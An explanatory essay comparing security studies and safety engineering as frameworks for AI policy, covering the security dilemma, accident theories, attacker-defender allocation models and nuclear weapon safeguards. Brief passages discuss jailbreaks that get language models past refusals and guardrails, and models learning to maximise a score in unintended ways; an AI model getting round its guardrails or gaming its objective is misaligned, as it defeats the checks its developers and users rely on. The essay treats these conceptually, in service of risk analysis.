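# Security studies and safety engineering as guides to AI policy

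## What do security studies and safety engineering each study?

Security studies and safety engineering are fields that study how to prevent harm. Security studies covers how to protect against an opponent who thinks and adapts. Safety engineering covers how to keep complex systems, such as aircraft, reactors and chemical plants, from causing unintended harm. Governments and AI companies now draw on both when they decide how to control artificial intelligence, and the advice they get often conflicts.

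*AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) illustrates the difference between safety and security with a message that Alice sends to Bob. Noise may corrupt the message on the way, so Alice adds a checksum, a short number that anyone can calculate from the message with a public formula. Bob repeats the calculation, and if his number differs from hers, he knows that something went wrong. This works well against noise because random corruption very rarely leaves a message and checksum that still match. But an eavesdropper, Eve, can replace the message and calculate a new checksum for her forgery, and Bob will notice nothing. To protect against Eve, Alice needs a message authentication code, which she calculates from the message and a secret key that only she and Bob hold.

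### The security tradition

Security studies examines harm from adversaries, who want the harm or accept it as a means to something else, and who change tactics when the defences change. A threat model is a description of who might attack, what they want and what they can do.

International security and cybersecurity share this starting point, and people often confuse them. International security, which is what "security studies" usually means, examines why states arm, when they fight and how they restrain each other. Cybersecurity is about protecting computers, networks and data. Lin and colleagues break a cybersecurity problem into an asset worth protecting, an adversary who wants to steal or damage it, and a vulnerability the adversary can exploit. An engineer who finds the vulnerability can often repair it. Foreign ministries have no equivalent of a software patch, and no police force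 above states can make them keep their promises. Scholars of international security call this lack of an enforcer anarchy, and much of their advice starts from it.

Deterrence is the best known of their tools. A state threatens to answer an attack with retaliation so damaging that attacking makes no sense. The threat works only if the other side believes that the weapons needed to retaliate would survive the attack and that the leaders would use them. In arms control, rivals agree to limit what they build or deploy, so each must consider what would happen if it complied and the other cheated. Non-proliferation aims to stop those who lack a weapon from acquiring it. The main example is the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, under which states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspections. Export controls serve the same end by requiring a licence to sell abroad the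 goods, software or knowledge that a weapons programme would need. Many of these items are dual-use, meaning that they also have civilian uses, so export controls obstruct some harmless trade.

All of these measures can alarm the people they are aimed at. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, the political scientist Robert Jervis (1978) gave the standard account of this security dilemma, in which many of the ways a state makes itself more secure make other states less secure. A householder can put bars on the windows without threatening the neighbours. But Britain before the First World War needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, and any navy that large could also raid coasts, cut off trade and isolate colonies. Germany had to plan for what the fleet could do, whatever Britain intended.

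Jervis explains the logic with two games in which two players each choose to cooperate (C) or defect (D). Each outcome lists a player's own move first. In the Stag Hunt, hunters who cooperate catch a stag, but one who runs off after a rabbit ruins the hunt for the others. Each player ranks the outcomes CC > DC > DD > CD. Nobody gains by defecting when the other player cooperates, but cooperation still collapses if each hunter suspects that the other will defect. In the Prisoner's Dilemma the ranking is DC > CC > DD > CD, so players are also tempted to defect against a partner who cooperates. Disarmament can resemble either game. Jervis argues that the security dilemma is driven most strongly by the harm a state suffers in CD, where it has disarmed and its rival has not. A state can wait and see if it could survive being cheated, but otherwise it has to treat ambiguous signs as threats.

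Jervis quotes a British army memorandum of 1903 that illustrates this reasoning. It considered a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. Britain would gain a defensive advantage if it alone built a line, while Russia would gain an offensive advantage if it alone built one. If both built, the advantages would cancel out and Britain would have spent a good deal of money for no gain. The memorandum therefore favoured building but, as Jervis points out, never mentioned the possibility that neither side would build.

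According to *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma*, the dilemma eases if defence has the advantage over attack or if defensive forces look different from offensive ones. Where neither condition holds, a peaceful state cannot protect itself without looking like an aggressor, and striking first may be advantageous. Trager (2024), in *The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, questions whether the first condition always helps, arguing that the welfare of states follows a U-shape as attack becomes easier. When attack has a very large advantage, wars are likely but tend to be short and do less damage. States fare worst in the middle, where they must pay for heavy armaments to deter attacks and wars are long and destructive when they occur. If that is right, a small shift towards defence could leave everyone worse off.

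Security studies is about deliberate opponents, but one of its central theories explains how two governments that both prefer peace can still frighten each other into an arms race that neither wanted.

### The safety tradition

The safety tradition is the engineering and organisational study of accidents. An accident is unintended harm caused by faults, design, operation or the way parts interact. A hazard is a state of a system, such as flammable vapour in a room with a spark source, that can lead to harm under foreseeable conditions. Hazard analysis is the systematic search for the ways a system could reach such a state.

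One old approach to safety is to make parts that rarely break and work out what happens when they do. Engineers draw a fault tree, which starts with the event they fear and traces it back through "and" and "or" branches to the failures of single parts. Suppose a reactor loses cooling only if two pumps both fail, and each pump fails one time in a thousand when needed. If the failures are independent, the reactor loses cooling one time in a million. But if one maintenance error can disable both pumps, and that error occurs one time in ten thousand, it is a hundred times as likely as the calculated double failure. *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009) gives the space shuttle Challenger as a real case. Its joints had a primary and a backup seal, but the failure of the primary led to the failure of the backup. Having a backup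 had also helped persuade managers that a launch in cold weather was safe.

The sociologist Charles Perrow drew a bleaker conclusion from the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. He argued that in some systems a small local fault will eventually grow into a disaster, however careful the staff. These systems are interactively complex, so their parts affect each other in ways that designers did not foresee and operators cannot follow. They are also tightly coupled, so one event triggers the next before anyone can step in. Perrow called the resulting disasters normal accidents. Adding backups does not solve the problem, because each backup is another part that can interact with the rest.

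Perrow's theory has done badly at predicting which industries are dangerous. He put aircraft in the most dangerous corner of his chart and mining in a fairly safe one, yet Leveson and colleagues observe that commercial aviation has a remarkably low accident rate and that mining has always been dangerous. Perrow admitted that he might have judged how complex and coupled an industry was partly from how often it had accidents, which would make the argument circular. The critics' explanation is that engineers choose how tightly to couple a design. Air traffic control, for example, is safe because its designers divided the sky into separate sectors and kept aircraft far enough apart for a controller to correct a mistake. Perrow's theory is still useful as an account of which design features to avoid.

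A group of researchers including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin instead studied organisations that ran dangerous technology with very few accidents, including aircraft carriers, air traffic control, power grids and nuclear plants. They called these high-reliability organisations. In *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations*, Dietterich (2018) summarises the habits that this research found. Staff are preoccupied with failure and study near misses, events that could have caused harm but did not. They distrust simple explanations and practise improvising, while a small group constantly watches how the system really behaves. Staff of any rank can raise an alarm and halt operations.

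On an aircraft carrier, even the lowest-ranking sailor can call off a landing. Leveson and colleagues think people draw too much from such examples. The rule works because calling off a landing at sea nearly always puts the aircraft in a safe state. At a busy airport, a pilot who abandons a landing may fly into the path of a plane taking off from a crossing runway. They also object that the researchers picked organisations for their good records, which cannot show that the organisations' habits caused those records. The organisations had other advantages too. Their technology was stable and their staff understood it almost completely, and their missions seldom competed with safety because the carriers were operating in peacetime. No clean test has settled the argument between the two schools, and even Scott Sagan's history of near misses with nuclear weapons can be read as supporting either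 side. For a young industry with fast-changing technology, the objection about stability seems the most serious.

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, thinks both schools wrongly assume that accidents begin when something fails. Reliability is the probability that a part does what its specification requires. Safety is freedom from unacceptable losses, and a system can have either without the other. Reactors of the Chernobyl design, for example, have a calculated mean time between failures of 10,000 years. Her clearest example is the Mars Polar Lander, whose legs produced a burst of spurious signals when they unfolded during descent, as expected. The software treated the signals as a touchdown, as its specification required, and shut off the engines. The spacecraft fell and was destroyed. The legs, software and engines had all met their requirements, but the designers had overlooked how they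 would interact.

Leveson therefore treats safety as a problem of control. The trade magazine *Control* quotes her describing safety as "an emergent property that arises when components interact within a larger context." The controls include software and valves, but also managers, inspectors and legislators, who each set limits for the level below and need accurate reports from it. An accident means that somewhere in this structure the limits were wrong, nobody enforced them, or the reports came too late. Regulators are a weak point because, as she warns in *Engineering a Safer World*, standards can take years to change.

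Evidence from aviation supports her on the main point. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes how engineers certify a system such as an autopilot. The engineers describe the environment it will work in, state what it must do, search for hazards, write safety requirements and check that these deal with every hazard. Only then do they specify the design, build it and verify that it meets the requirements. Finally, they must persuade a regulator that the system is acceptably safe for its stated use, with a structured argument backed by evidence, called a safety case. Engineers repeat much of this work because a remedy can create a new hazard. For example, a fire suppression system can go off when there is no fire. Bloomfield and Rushby report that no accident of a modern aircraft has come from a failure to verify the design against its requirements. The problem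 has always been a gap in the requirements themselves. In the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, nobody had dealt properly with what a fault in a single sensor could do.

Safety researchers disagree about what their field has done. The psychologist Erik Hollnagel divides it into "Safety-I", which counts what goes wrong, and a newer "Safety-II", which studies why things usually go right. Leveson (2020) replies in *Safety III* that Safety-I bears little resemblance to what safety engineers have done for at least 70 years.

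### Four points of comparison

*AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) compares the safety and security traditions, as they apply to AI, on four dimensions.

The two fields differ first in what they protect. Safety work tries to keep a system from harming the world around it, and security work tries to keep attackers from damaging or exploiting the system. This difference explains a dispute about jailbreaks, which are inputs that trick a language model into answering requests it has been trained to refuse. Critics say that a jailbroken model's instructions for a bomb are often too crude to matter. That objection is relevant to a safety engineer, because the harm is small. For a security researcher, as Qi and colleagues explain, the jailbreak still matters because an attacker has removed a guardrail the system is supposed to have. It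 would be better to learn how to defend guardrails before the models they protect contain information worth stealing.

Security studies also assumes an adversary, whereas safety engineering mostly looks for design flaws, unusual conditions and user mistakes. Safety engineers can therefore correctly find that a filter on a model's outputs considerably reduces accidental harm, while security researchers correctly find that any determined attacker can get past it. The boundary is blurred in practice, because some people give a chatbot hostile inputs out of boredom or curiosity.

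The third dimension, problem framing, concerns how to reason about risk. Accident rates are fairly stable over time, so engineers can estimate them from past data and work to reduce the average loss. An attacker looks for the worst case and repeats it. Qi and colleagues give the example of a failure that would happen by chance once in a million uses, but that an attacker who controls the trigger can cause every time. Security researchers therefore try to minimise the largest loss an attacker could cause, and they tend to reject a defence once a single attack gets past it.

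Safety and security also differ in governance and liability. In aviation, safety rules cover the condition of the aircraft and the procedures for flying it, while security rules cover passenger screening, cockpit doors and armed officers. Different experts write and enforce the two sets. Research funding is also divided. A US National Science Foundation programme for safe learning systems excludes research on defending them against adversaries, which the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, has funded separately. This division can leave gaps. The US Food and Drug Administration already required makers of medical devices to manage risk, yet in 2014 it had to issue separate guidance to get them to consider hackers. Courts may also treat safety and security differently. In the United States, a company that released a model with no guardrails could be liable for the harm that followed. If it had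 followed best practice and a user got past the guardrails, the user's act might break the legal link between the company and the harm. Qi and colleagues call this area of law unsettled, and such a rule would reward companies more for having guardrails than for making them hard to break.

### Misuse and the limits of a shorthand

In Bloomfield and Rushby's shorter version of the first dimension, safety is about harm the system does to its environment, and security is about harm the environment does to the system. This distinction is easy to remember and works well for an autopilot. An autopilot that dives without a command is a safety problem, and a hacker who reprograms it is a security problem that soon becomes a safety problem.

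This shorthand fails on misuse. Suppose someone asks a chatbot how to make a poison, gets a good answer and uses it. Under the shorthand, this is a safety problem because the harm runs outwards from the system. But the user is an adversary who would have rephrased the question if the first attempt had failed. And nothing has harmed the system, which did what its user asked.

Sorting by intent, as Lin and colleagues prefer, does not entirely solve the problem. They define AI safety as avoiding "unintended harmful outcomes" and AI security as resisting intentional attacks on a system's data, algorithms or operations. If the poisoner had to trick the model to get past a filter, Lin and colleagues would call it a security failure. If there was no filter, the case fits neither definition well, because nobody attacked the model, and the user intended the harm though the developer did not.

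The shorthand is wrong because it describes cybersecurity. People in international security have always worried about equipment that works perfectly in the wrong hands. A centrifuge enriching uranium for a bomb has not been harmed by its environment, and export controls exist to keep it away from the bomb-maker. People who learn the word "security" from computer science tend to miss this half of its meaning, which is often the more important half in AI policy.

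### What "AI safety" covers

The AI safety field grew up in the mid-2000s around worries about hypothetical machines more capable than people. It did not begin as a branch of safety engineering, though its name suggests that it is one. It consists mainly of researchers working on catastrophic risk and on alignment, the problem of getting AI models to pursue the aims their developers and users intend. Misalignment is the failure to achieve this.

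Some writers want AI safety to become a branch of engineering. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, call this the Engineering Conception. It counts research as AI safety to the extent that the research applies the distinctive methods of safety engineering, such as identifying hazards and analysing risks. Research on how a model can learn to maximise a score in ways its designers never wanted fits this definition, because it is a search for hazards. But the definition would exclude much of the field's best known work, including the philosophical argument that machines with very different goals would all have reason to gather resources, attempts to estimate the probability of catastrophe, and proposals to license models according to the computing power used to train them. Harding and Kirk-Giannini reject the Engineering Conception for that reason. They also reject the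 common practice of reserving the term "AI safety" for work on future catastrophes, and would include any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI, including bias and invasions of privacy.

Safety engineers have the opposite complaint, that the field uses the word "safety" without their methods. Bloomfield and Rushby examined company and national frameworks for AI safety in 2024 and found little of the process used to certify an autopilot. They concede that some of the difficulty in applying that process to AI is real. The US aviation regulator approves software only as part of a particular aircraft, because hazards exist only in a particular setting, but the developer of a general-purpose model does not know where people will use it. No one can yet explain in detail how such a model works, either, so evaluators are left with weaker methods such as red-teaming, a practice borrowed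 from the security tradition in which people or machines deliberately try to make a system fail.

English has separate words for safety and security, but Chinese uses *anquan* for both, and Russian uses *bezopasnost*. This has mattered in diplomacy. When American officials considered sharing nuclear expertise with other countries, Qi and colleagues note, safety techniques were often easier to share than security techniques, which could reveal weaknesses in America's defences. The negotiators had to spell out which they meant. In 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, a change that cannot be expressed with the ordinary Chinese word.

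In *此安全非彼安全* (*Not All anquan Is the Same*), Zhao (2026) proposes that Chinese engineers keep *anquan* for safety and use *anbao*, a word associated with guarding and protection, for security. His example is a self-driving car whose makers argue that they have dealt with every hazard they identified. That argument fails if an attacker can get a false software update past the car's checks. Zhao warns that if the review documents call both matters *anquan*, reviewers may ask only whether the list of hazards is complete and never ask for a threat model.

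## How does an intelligent adversary change the calculation of risk?

Attackers, unlike accidents, respond to defences. A safety engineer trying to reduce the average loss and a security analyst trying to limit the worst loss can therefore study the same sites, budget and damage figures and both be right to recommend spending the money in different places.

For each site i, let vᵢ be the loss if things go wrong, cᵢ the amount the defender spends on protection there, and pᵢ(cᵢ) the chance that a dangerous event does its damage, which falls as spending rises. Accidents also have a rate hᵢ, the number of dangerous events a year, which stays the same wherever the defender spends. The expected yearly loss from accidents is a sum over all the sites:

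Σ hᵢ × pᵢ(cᵢ) × vᵢ

The defender minimises this sum by putting each dollar where it takes most off the total. But an attacker who can strike only once, and wants to do as much damage as possible, will pick the site where pᵢ(cᵢ) × vᵢ is largest. Game theorists call this choice the attacker's best reply. The defender now has to minimise the largest of these figures:

maxᵢ [pᵢ(cᵢ) × vᵢ]

The rates hᵢ have dropped out, because the place of the attack now depends on the defender's own spending.

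### Two sites and one unit of protection

Suppose a disaster would cause damage of 100 at site A and 60 at site B. Accidents cause 0.01 disasters a year at A and 0.04 at B. The defender has one unit of protection, which they can give to one site or divide between the two. A full unit halves the risk at a site, and a fraction cuts it in proportion, so half a unit cuts it by a quarter.

With no protection, accidents cause an average loss of 0.01 × 100 + 0.04 × 60 = 3.4 a year. Spending the whole unit at A reduces this to 0.5 + 2.4 = 2.9, while spending it at B reduces it to 1 + 1.2 = 2.2. Any fraction of the unit prevents more loss at B than at A, so B should get all of it.

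The threat is now an attacker instead of accidents, and the attacker will certainly strike one of the two sites, once. An attack on an unprotected site succeeds half the time, and a full unit of protection halves that chance. The attacker places the same value on each site as the defender does and can see the defences before choosing a target.

If all the protection is at B, the expected loss from an attack there falls from 30 to 15, and the attacker strikes A, where the expected loss is 50. The attacker would have done the same with no protection at all, so the best plan against accidents does not reduce the loss from this attacker. If all the protection is at A, the expected loss there falls to 25, and the attacker strikes B instead, where the expected loss is 30.

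Splitting the unit of protection between the two sites does better than giving it all to one. If A gets a share x, the expected loss is 50 − 25x from an attack on A and 15 + 15x from an attack on B. The attacker chooses the site with the higher expected loss, so the defender gains by moving protection there until the two losses are equal. This happens when 50 − 25x = 15 + 15x, which gives x = 0.875 and an expected loss of 28.1 from an attack on either site.

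| Where the protection goes | Accidents, loss per year | Attack on A | Attack on B | Attacker's best reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 3.4 | 50 | 30 | 50 |
| All at B | 2.2 | 50 | 15 | 50 |
| All at A | 2.9 | 25 | 30 | 30 |
| 0.875 at A, 0.125 at B | 2.8 | 28.1 | 28.1 | 28.1 |

The accident column gives losses per year and the others give losses per attack, so they are not directly comparable.

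*Choosing What to Protect* (Bier, 2005) discusses an American scheme to screen shipping containers at the foreign ports that sent 80% of the containers entering the country. The scheme would stop many weapons smugglers if they chose ports at random, but it might stop none if they could switch to the ports that sent the other 20%.

### Backups and shared causes

An adversary also changes the value of backups. Backups are already weaker than they look if they share a cause of failure, as the reactor's two pumps do. Suppose three barriers stand between a hazard and a disaster, and each fails one time in ten. If the failures are independent, all three fail together one time in 1,000 (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1).

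Suppose instead that 5% of each barrier's failures come from a cause that disables all three. Each barrier's failure probability of 0.1 then consists of 0.005 from the shared cause and 0.095 from its own faults. The probability that all three fail is about 0.005 + 0.095³, or 5.9 in 1,000, nearly six times the first figure. A fourth barrier of the same kind would lower this only to 5.1 in 1,000, whereas an engineer who assumed independence would expect 1 in 10,000.

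Engineers can estimate the 5% from maintenance records, but an adversary looks for the shared cause, such as a password that opens all three barriers or an employee with access to them. Once the adversary has it, the barriers fail together every time, and a fourth barrier with the same password adds nothing. The risk then depends on how hard the shared cause is to find and exploit, which records of accidental failures don't show. Adding people also carries risk, since an extra guard may be the insider, as Scott Sagan has argued.

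### Models of attackers and defenders

In the two-site example, the defender knew exactly what the attacker wanted. Researchers developed more general models after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when the American government had to divide large sums among thousands of possible targets. Robert Powell's *Defending against Terrorist Attacks with Limited Resources* (2007) starts with the case where protecting one site has no effect on the others. It then adds border defence and intelligence, which protect every site at once, and threats such as disease outbreaks, which may be natural or deliberate. Finally, it considers a defender who is unsure which targets the attacker prefers.

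The attacker and defender may also value targets differently. A terrorist group may care more about a famous statue than about a power station whose loss would do far more damage. *Sequential, nonzero-sum "Blotto"* (Powell, 2009) shows that a defender who moves first still does best by making the attacker's most attractive option as unattractive as possible, as in the two-site example.

Bier and the economists Santiago Oliveros and Larry Samuelson studied a defender who does not know the attacker's values. In their model, published in full in 2007, an attack on site i succeeds with probability pᵢ and gains the attacker aᵢ if it does. The attacker chooses the site where aᵢ × pᵢ is largest, but the defender has only a probability distribution over the possible values of aᵢ. One of the model's odd results is that a site can be too secure. If a minor target is almost impregnable, an attacker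 who would have been content with it may attack a major one instead. The defender might therefore do better to weaken the minor target, even if that saves no money, and occasional small attacks could be a sign that the defences are working.

A defender can also be right to leave a site undefended. In the two-site example, B would get no protection if its loss were below 50, because the attacker would still prefer A after A had received the whole unit. Bier applies this reasoning to American grants for terrorism preparedness, which guaranteed each state 0.75% of the total, and doubts that small states needed much additional protection. Grants to cities followed a similar pattern. *Hybrid defensive resource allocations in the face of partially strategic attackers* (Shan and Zhuang, 2013) gives figures showing that New York accounted for just over half of the expected property losses from terrorism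 in 47 urban areas but received 7% of the 2004 grants. Fresno received $7 million, although its expected losses were about one two-thousandth of New York's.

Having many targets makes defense harder. If the defender cannot tell N sites apart, each has a 1/N chance of attack, while the cost of protecting each one stays the same. With enough sites, protecting any of them costs more than it saves. Bier concludes that a defender should concentrate on a few especially attractive targets, or make attacking any site less worthwhile through better intelligence or the threat of retaliation. She models this deterrent as a minimum gain, K, below which the attacker does not attack. If K were 29 in the two-site example, putting all the defenses at A would still leave B worth attacking, but the best split between the sites would deter the attack.

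Owners who each defend their own site tend to spend too much in total, because some of their spending only diverts the attacker to a neighbour, who then spends more too. Bier suggests that American measures to secure the postal service may have moved some risk to private carriers such as Federal Express. An AI company that guards its models well might likewise send thieves to its rivals. Owners spend too little when one owner's protection also helps the others, because each hopes to benefit from everyone else's efforts. For example, a company that keeps a virus off its computers also prevents it from spreading from them to other companies.

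These models depend on parameters that are difficult to estimate, which is why Zhuang and Bier (2007), in *Balancing Terrorism and Natural Disasters*, offer theirs mainly for qualitative insight. Even the direction of an effect can be uncertain. In their model, attackers choose how much effort to make, and stronger defences may discourage them or lead them to try harder.

### The dispute over probabilistic analysis of attacks

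The American government began instead with probabilistic risk assessment, a method that engineers had developed for reactor accidents. The national laboratories proposed it when the government merged 22 agencies into the Department of Homeland Security. In the simplest version, the department's analysts multiplied three numbers: the probability of an attack (the threat), the probability that an attempted attack would succeed (the vulnerability), and the damage it would do (the consequence).

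The risk analyst Tony Cox criticised this formula in *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"* (2008). One of his objections is that the three numbers can be correlated, and multiplying them does not account for this. Suppose two ports would suffer the same damage. Analysts put threat and vulnerability at 0.5 each for the first port and 0.6 each for the second, so the second looks riskier, at 0.36 against 0.25. But if the first port is vulnerable because its guards are away half the time, and attackers can see when, every attack there will succeed. That raises the first port's figure to 0.5, above the second's. Cox's alternative, quoted in SecurityInfoWatch's *Study findings provide new insights into terrorism*, is a two-level model in which the defender predicts the attacker's best response to each possible defence and then chooses one.

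Barry Ezell and colleagues defended the probabilistic approach in 2010. They argued that expected damage is a useful first indicator of terrorism risk, and that all probabilities depend on what the analyst currently knows. An analyst can therefore estimate the probability of an attack in the same way as the probability of a reactor fault.

Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, replied that an attacker, unlike a reactor, can learn what a risk analysis says and act on it. Suppose experts rank five possible attacks from most to least likely, and an attacker learns the ranking. The attacker avoids the top two because the defender may be ready for them, and the bottom two because they may be too difficult, and so carries out the third. The attacks the experts thought most likely now have no chance of happening. A different attacker might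 trust the experts' judgement of which attack would work best and carry out the one they ranked first. The experts' prediction would then come true whichever attack they had put first, even if they had ranked them at random.

Secrecy does not solve the problem. In Brown and Cox's main example, an attacker can carry out one of two plans, X or Y. Both sides initially believe X has a 30% chance of success and Y has 60%. A successful attack would kill a million people. The defender can prepare heavily for one plan, cutting the deaths from it to 100,000, or lightly for both, cutting the deaths from either to 200,000. An analyst using the conventional method would predict plan Y and prepare for it alone.

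But suppose the attacker can find out in advance whether Y will work. There is a 60% chance that it will, in which case the attacker uses it. Otherwise the attacker falls back on X, which succeeds 30% of the time. Preparing for Y alone saves 0.6 × 900,000 = 540,000 lives on average, while preparing lightly for both saves 0.6 × 800,000 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000 = 576,000. If the attacker's research were less informative, and showed only whether Y's chance of success was 40% or 80%, the attacker would choose Y in either case and the conventional answer would be correct.

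Brown and Cox go too far in saying that the defender is safest when the attacker can research both plans. They reason that 28% of the time the attacker learns that neither plan will work and stays at home. But the other 72% of the time the attacker picks a plan that is certain to succeed. Without research, the attacker would always attack, using plan Y, and would succeed only 60% of the time.

In the last example, the defender has historical data on two methods of attack and can improve the defences against one of them. The attacker also knows which attacks elite teams carried out.

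| Successful attacks | Method 1 | Method 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Elite teams | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary teams | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All teams | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

The defender sees only the bottom row and strengthens the defences against method 1. But both kinds of team succeed more often with method 2, and method 1 looks more dangerous only because elite teams have favoured it. If the new defences push attackers towards method 2, each kind of team's success rate will roughly double. The figures are invented, and a rate based on 11 attacks might not hold for a thousand, but the example shows how a defender with accurate records can still make things worse.

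Ezell and a colleague answered in a letter that intelligence analysts do consider what terrorists know, and that toy examples do not show that other methods would work on real problems. Brown and Cox (2011), in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, reply that analysts cannot consider something only the terrorists know, and that one counterexample is enough to refute a general claim. Ezell also cited the standards of a Pentagon system for predicting political crises: 80% accuracy and 70% precision. According to an evaluation that Brown and Cox quote, a naive model could come close to those scores largely by predicting that existing conflicts would continue, but it would miss the start and end of every conflict.

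Brown and Cox are right that the formula can mislead decisions about spending, though their examples do not show how often it does so in practice. Ezell and colleagues are right that probabilities can describe uncertainty about people as well as about equipment. Bier's defender also uses probabilities, but only to describe uncertainty about what the attacker wants. The defender then works out the probability of an attack on each site from those wants and the defences, and recalculates it for every plan. The mistake is to judge spending by a fixed probability of attack when the spending would change that probability. This may be why the National Academies' *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) could accept risk as "a function of" threat, vulnerability and consequence. A function, unlike a simple product, allows the three to affect each other.

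### When each method is sound

Multiplying each possible loss by its probability and adding up the results is sound when the source of the harm cannot notice the defences and respond, as with corrosion, bad weather or honest mistakes. It also works for much of what follows an attack, since a fire spreads the same way whether or not someone lit it on purpose. But the figures apply only to the conditions that produced them, so a failure rate from ordinary use of an AI model is a poor guide to what a determined attacker could get from it. A measure that attackers can defeat may still prevent accidents, as output filters do. Qi and colleagues cite research on image classifiers in which a defence that attackers had already defeated still made the classifiers considerably more robust to ordinary image corruption.

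Many sites face both accidents and attacks, so the defender has to add the losses from each. Suppose the sites in the earlier example suffer accidents at the same rates as before and also q attacks a year, and that the same protection works against both. Moving from the best plan for accidents to the best plan for attacks raises the yearly accident loss from 2.2 to 2.8 and cuts the loss per attack from 50 to 28.1. The move is worthwhile if q is above 0.028, or about one attack every 36 years. The defender only needs to judge whether attacks are likely to be more frequent than that, which doesn't require a precise forecast.

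Zhuang and Bier find that when there are many targets, protection against natural disasters becomes more worthwhile relative to protection against terrorism, because attackers, unlike floods, can avoid a strengthened site. For this reason, they suggest that the Department of Homeland Security may have overemphasized terrorism, though they do not extend the criticism to intelligence or border security.

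A defender may not know whether an attacker will adapt to the defences. Shan and Zhuang studied this problem using data for 47 urban areas and a budget of $675 million. In one case, a non-strategic attacker would strike New York or Chicago with equal probability, whatever the defences. A defender sure of facing this attacker spends everything on those two cities and cuts the expected loss from an attack on either to about $7.5 million. This leaves San Francisco undefended, with an expected loss of $57 million if it is attacked. A defender who assumes a strategic attacker spreads the money over six cities and holds the expected loss in each to about $21 million. Compared with this plan, defending only two cities saves about $13 million if the attacker is non-strategic and costs an extra $36 million if the attacker is strategic, so it is the better choice only if the chance of a non-strategic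 attacker is above 73%.

That threshold was at least 73% in all their main cases and 58% when they varied the budget, though it can fall below 50% in extreme cases. They also assumed the defender knows exactly how a non-strategic attacker would behave, which makes the narrow plan look better than it would in practice. When a defender cannot tell which kind of attacker to expect, planning for a strategic one is usually safer.

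A poorly informed attacker can still be hard to defend against. Suppose the attacker in the two-site example cannot see the defences but knows the size of the budget and the effect of protection. By striking A with probability 3/8 and B with probability 5/8, this attacker can cause an expected loss of 28.1 however the defender divides the unit. The defender does better only if the attacker is also naive. If the attacker always strikes the more valuable site, for example, putting the whole unit at A reduces the loss to 25.

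Bier finds that a defender who has chosen defences well should generally publicise them, since a visible defence can deter an attacker or steer them to a less damaging target. Secrecy is more useful when the defender cannot divide the protection. If the protection in the example were a single guard, posting the guard openly at A would leave a loss of 30. Choosing the site in secret each day, with a 7/8 chance of A, would bring the expected loss back down to 28.1. Air marshals, who travel on a few flights, work this way.

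Secrecy also helps when protecting a site could reveal its weakness. Powell (2007), in *Allocating Defensive Resources with Private Information about Vulnerability*, describes the dilemma of a defender who knows that one site is badly exposed. Extra spending would protect the site but might also draw an attacker's attention to it. Concealment is easiest at short events, where an attacker has little time to study the security arrangements. The defender of a site that will be there for decades should assume that someone will eventually work out how it is protected.

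## What happened when safety and security rules met in other technologies?

Nuclear weapons, nuclear power stations, airliners and virus laboratories can all do great harm, accidentally or deliberately. The institutions in charge of them have written rules against both dangers for decades, and some of those rules have conflicted.

### Nuclear weapons

A government that relies on nuclear deterrence wants its weapons to work whenever it gives a valid order and never otherwise. The political scientist Peter Feaver called this the always/never dilemma. An enemy who doubts that the weapons will work when ordered may risk an attack. The "never" covers accidents as well as use by a thief, a rogue officer or an ally acting alone. Most safeguards against these also add a step that could fail in a war.

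American engineers dealt with accidents and unauthorised use separately. To keep an accident from causing a nuclear explosion, they gave later nuclear weapons "strong links" and "weak links". A strong link is a switch that keeps electricity away from the detonators until it receives a signal that a crash or a lightning strike is very unlikely to produce. A weak link is a part the weapon needs in order to explode, and it is built to fail in a fire before the strong link does. The official goal, set in 1968, was that a weapon in an accident should have less than a one in a million chance of producing a nuclear explosion.

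To prevent unauthorised use, American weapons engineers invented the permissive action link, a coded lock that stops anyone without the code from arming a nuclear weapon. Later versions disable the weapon after several wrong codes. In 1960, members of Congress touring bases in Europe found American nuclear bombs mounted on allied aircraft, guarded by a single American sentry. In 1962, President Kennedy ordered locks for the weapons in Europe.

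Commanders worried that the codes might not reach them in a war, and the United States did not apply the locks evenly. The Navy's missile submarines went without the locks throughout the Cold War, because a submarine might be out of contact when it had to fire. The Navy relied instead on procedures that required several officers to act together. Bruce Blair, a former launch officer, said that the Air Force had set the code for its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros and left it there until 1977, but the Air Force denied this. The locks were easiest to accept where theft was a real danger and communications were good.

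In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Scott Sagan used declassified records and interviews to test the theory of normal accidents against the work on high-reliability organisations. He chose the American nuclear arsenal because its record, with no accidental war and no accidental nuclear explosion, seemed to support the high-reliability school. But he found many near misses, some of them caused by safety and security measures.

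On the night of 25 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and set off the sabotage alarm. The alarm also rang at other bases in the region, but at Volk Field in Wisconsin, faulty wiring set off the wrong one, which ordered nuclear-armed interceptors into the air. The pilots knew there would be no drills during the crisis, so they thought war had begun. An officer stopped them by driving onto the runway and flashing his lights.

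A backup for a warning system caused another accident. The Air Force kept a bomber flying near its early-warning radar at Thule in Greenland, so that if the radar went silent, the crew could report whether an attack had destroyed it. In January 1968, a bomber on this duty caught fire and crashed a few miles from the base with four hydrogen bombs on board. The bombs' conventional explosives went off and scattered plutonium over the ice, but there was no nuclear explosion. Sagan pointed out that if the aircraft had hit the radar, or if a bomb had set off a nuclear explosion, commanders in America would have seen the signs they expected from a Soviet attack.

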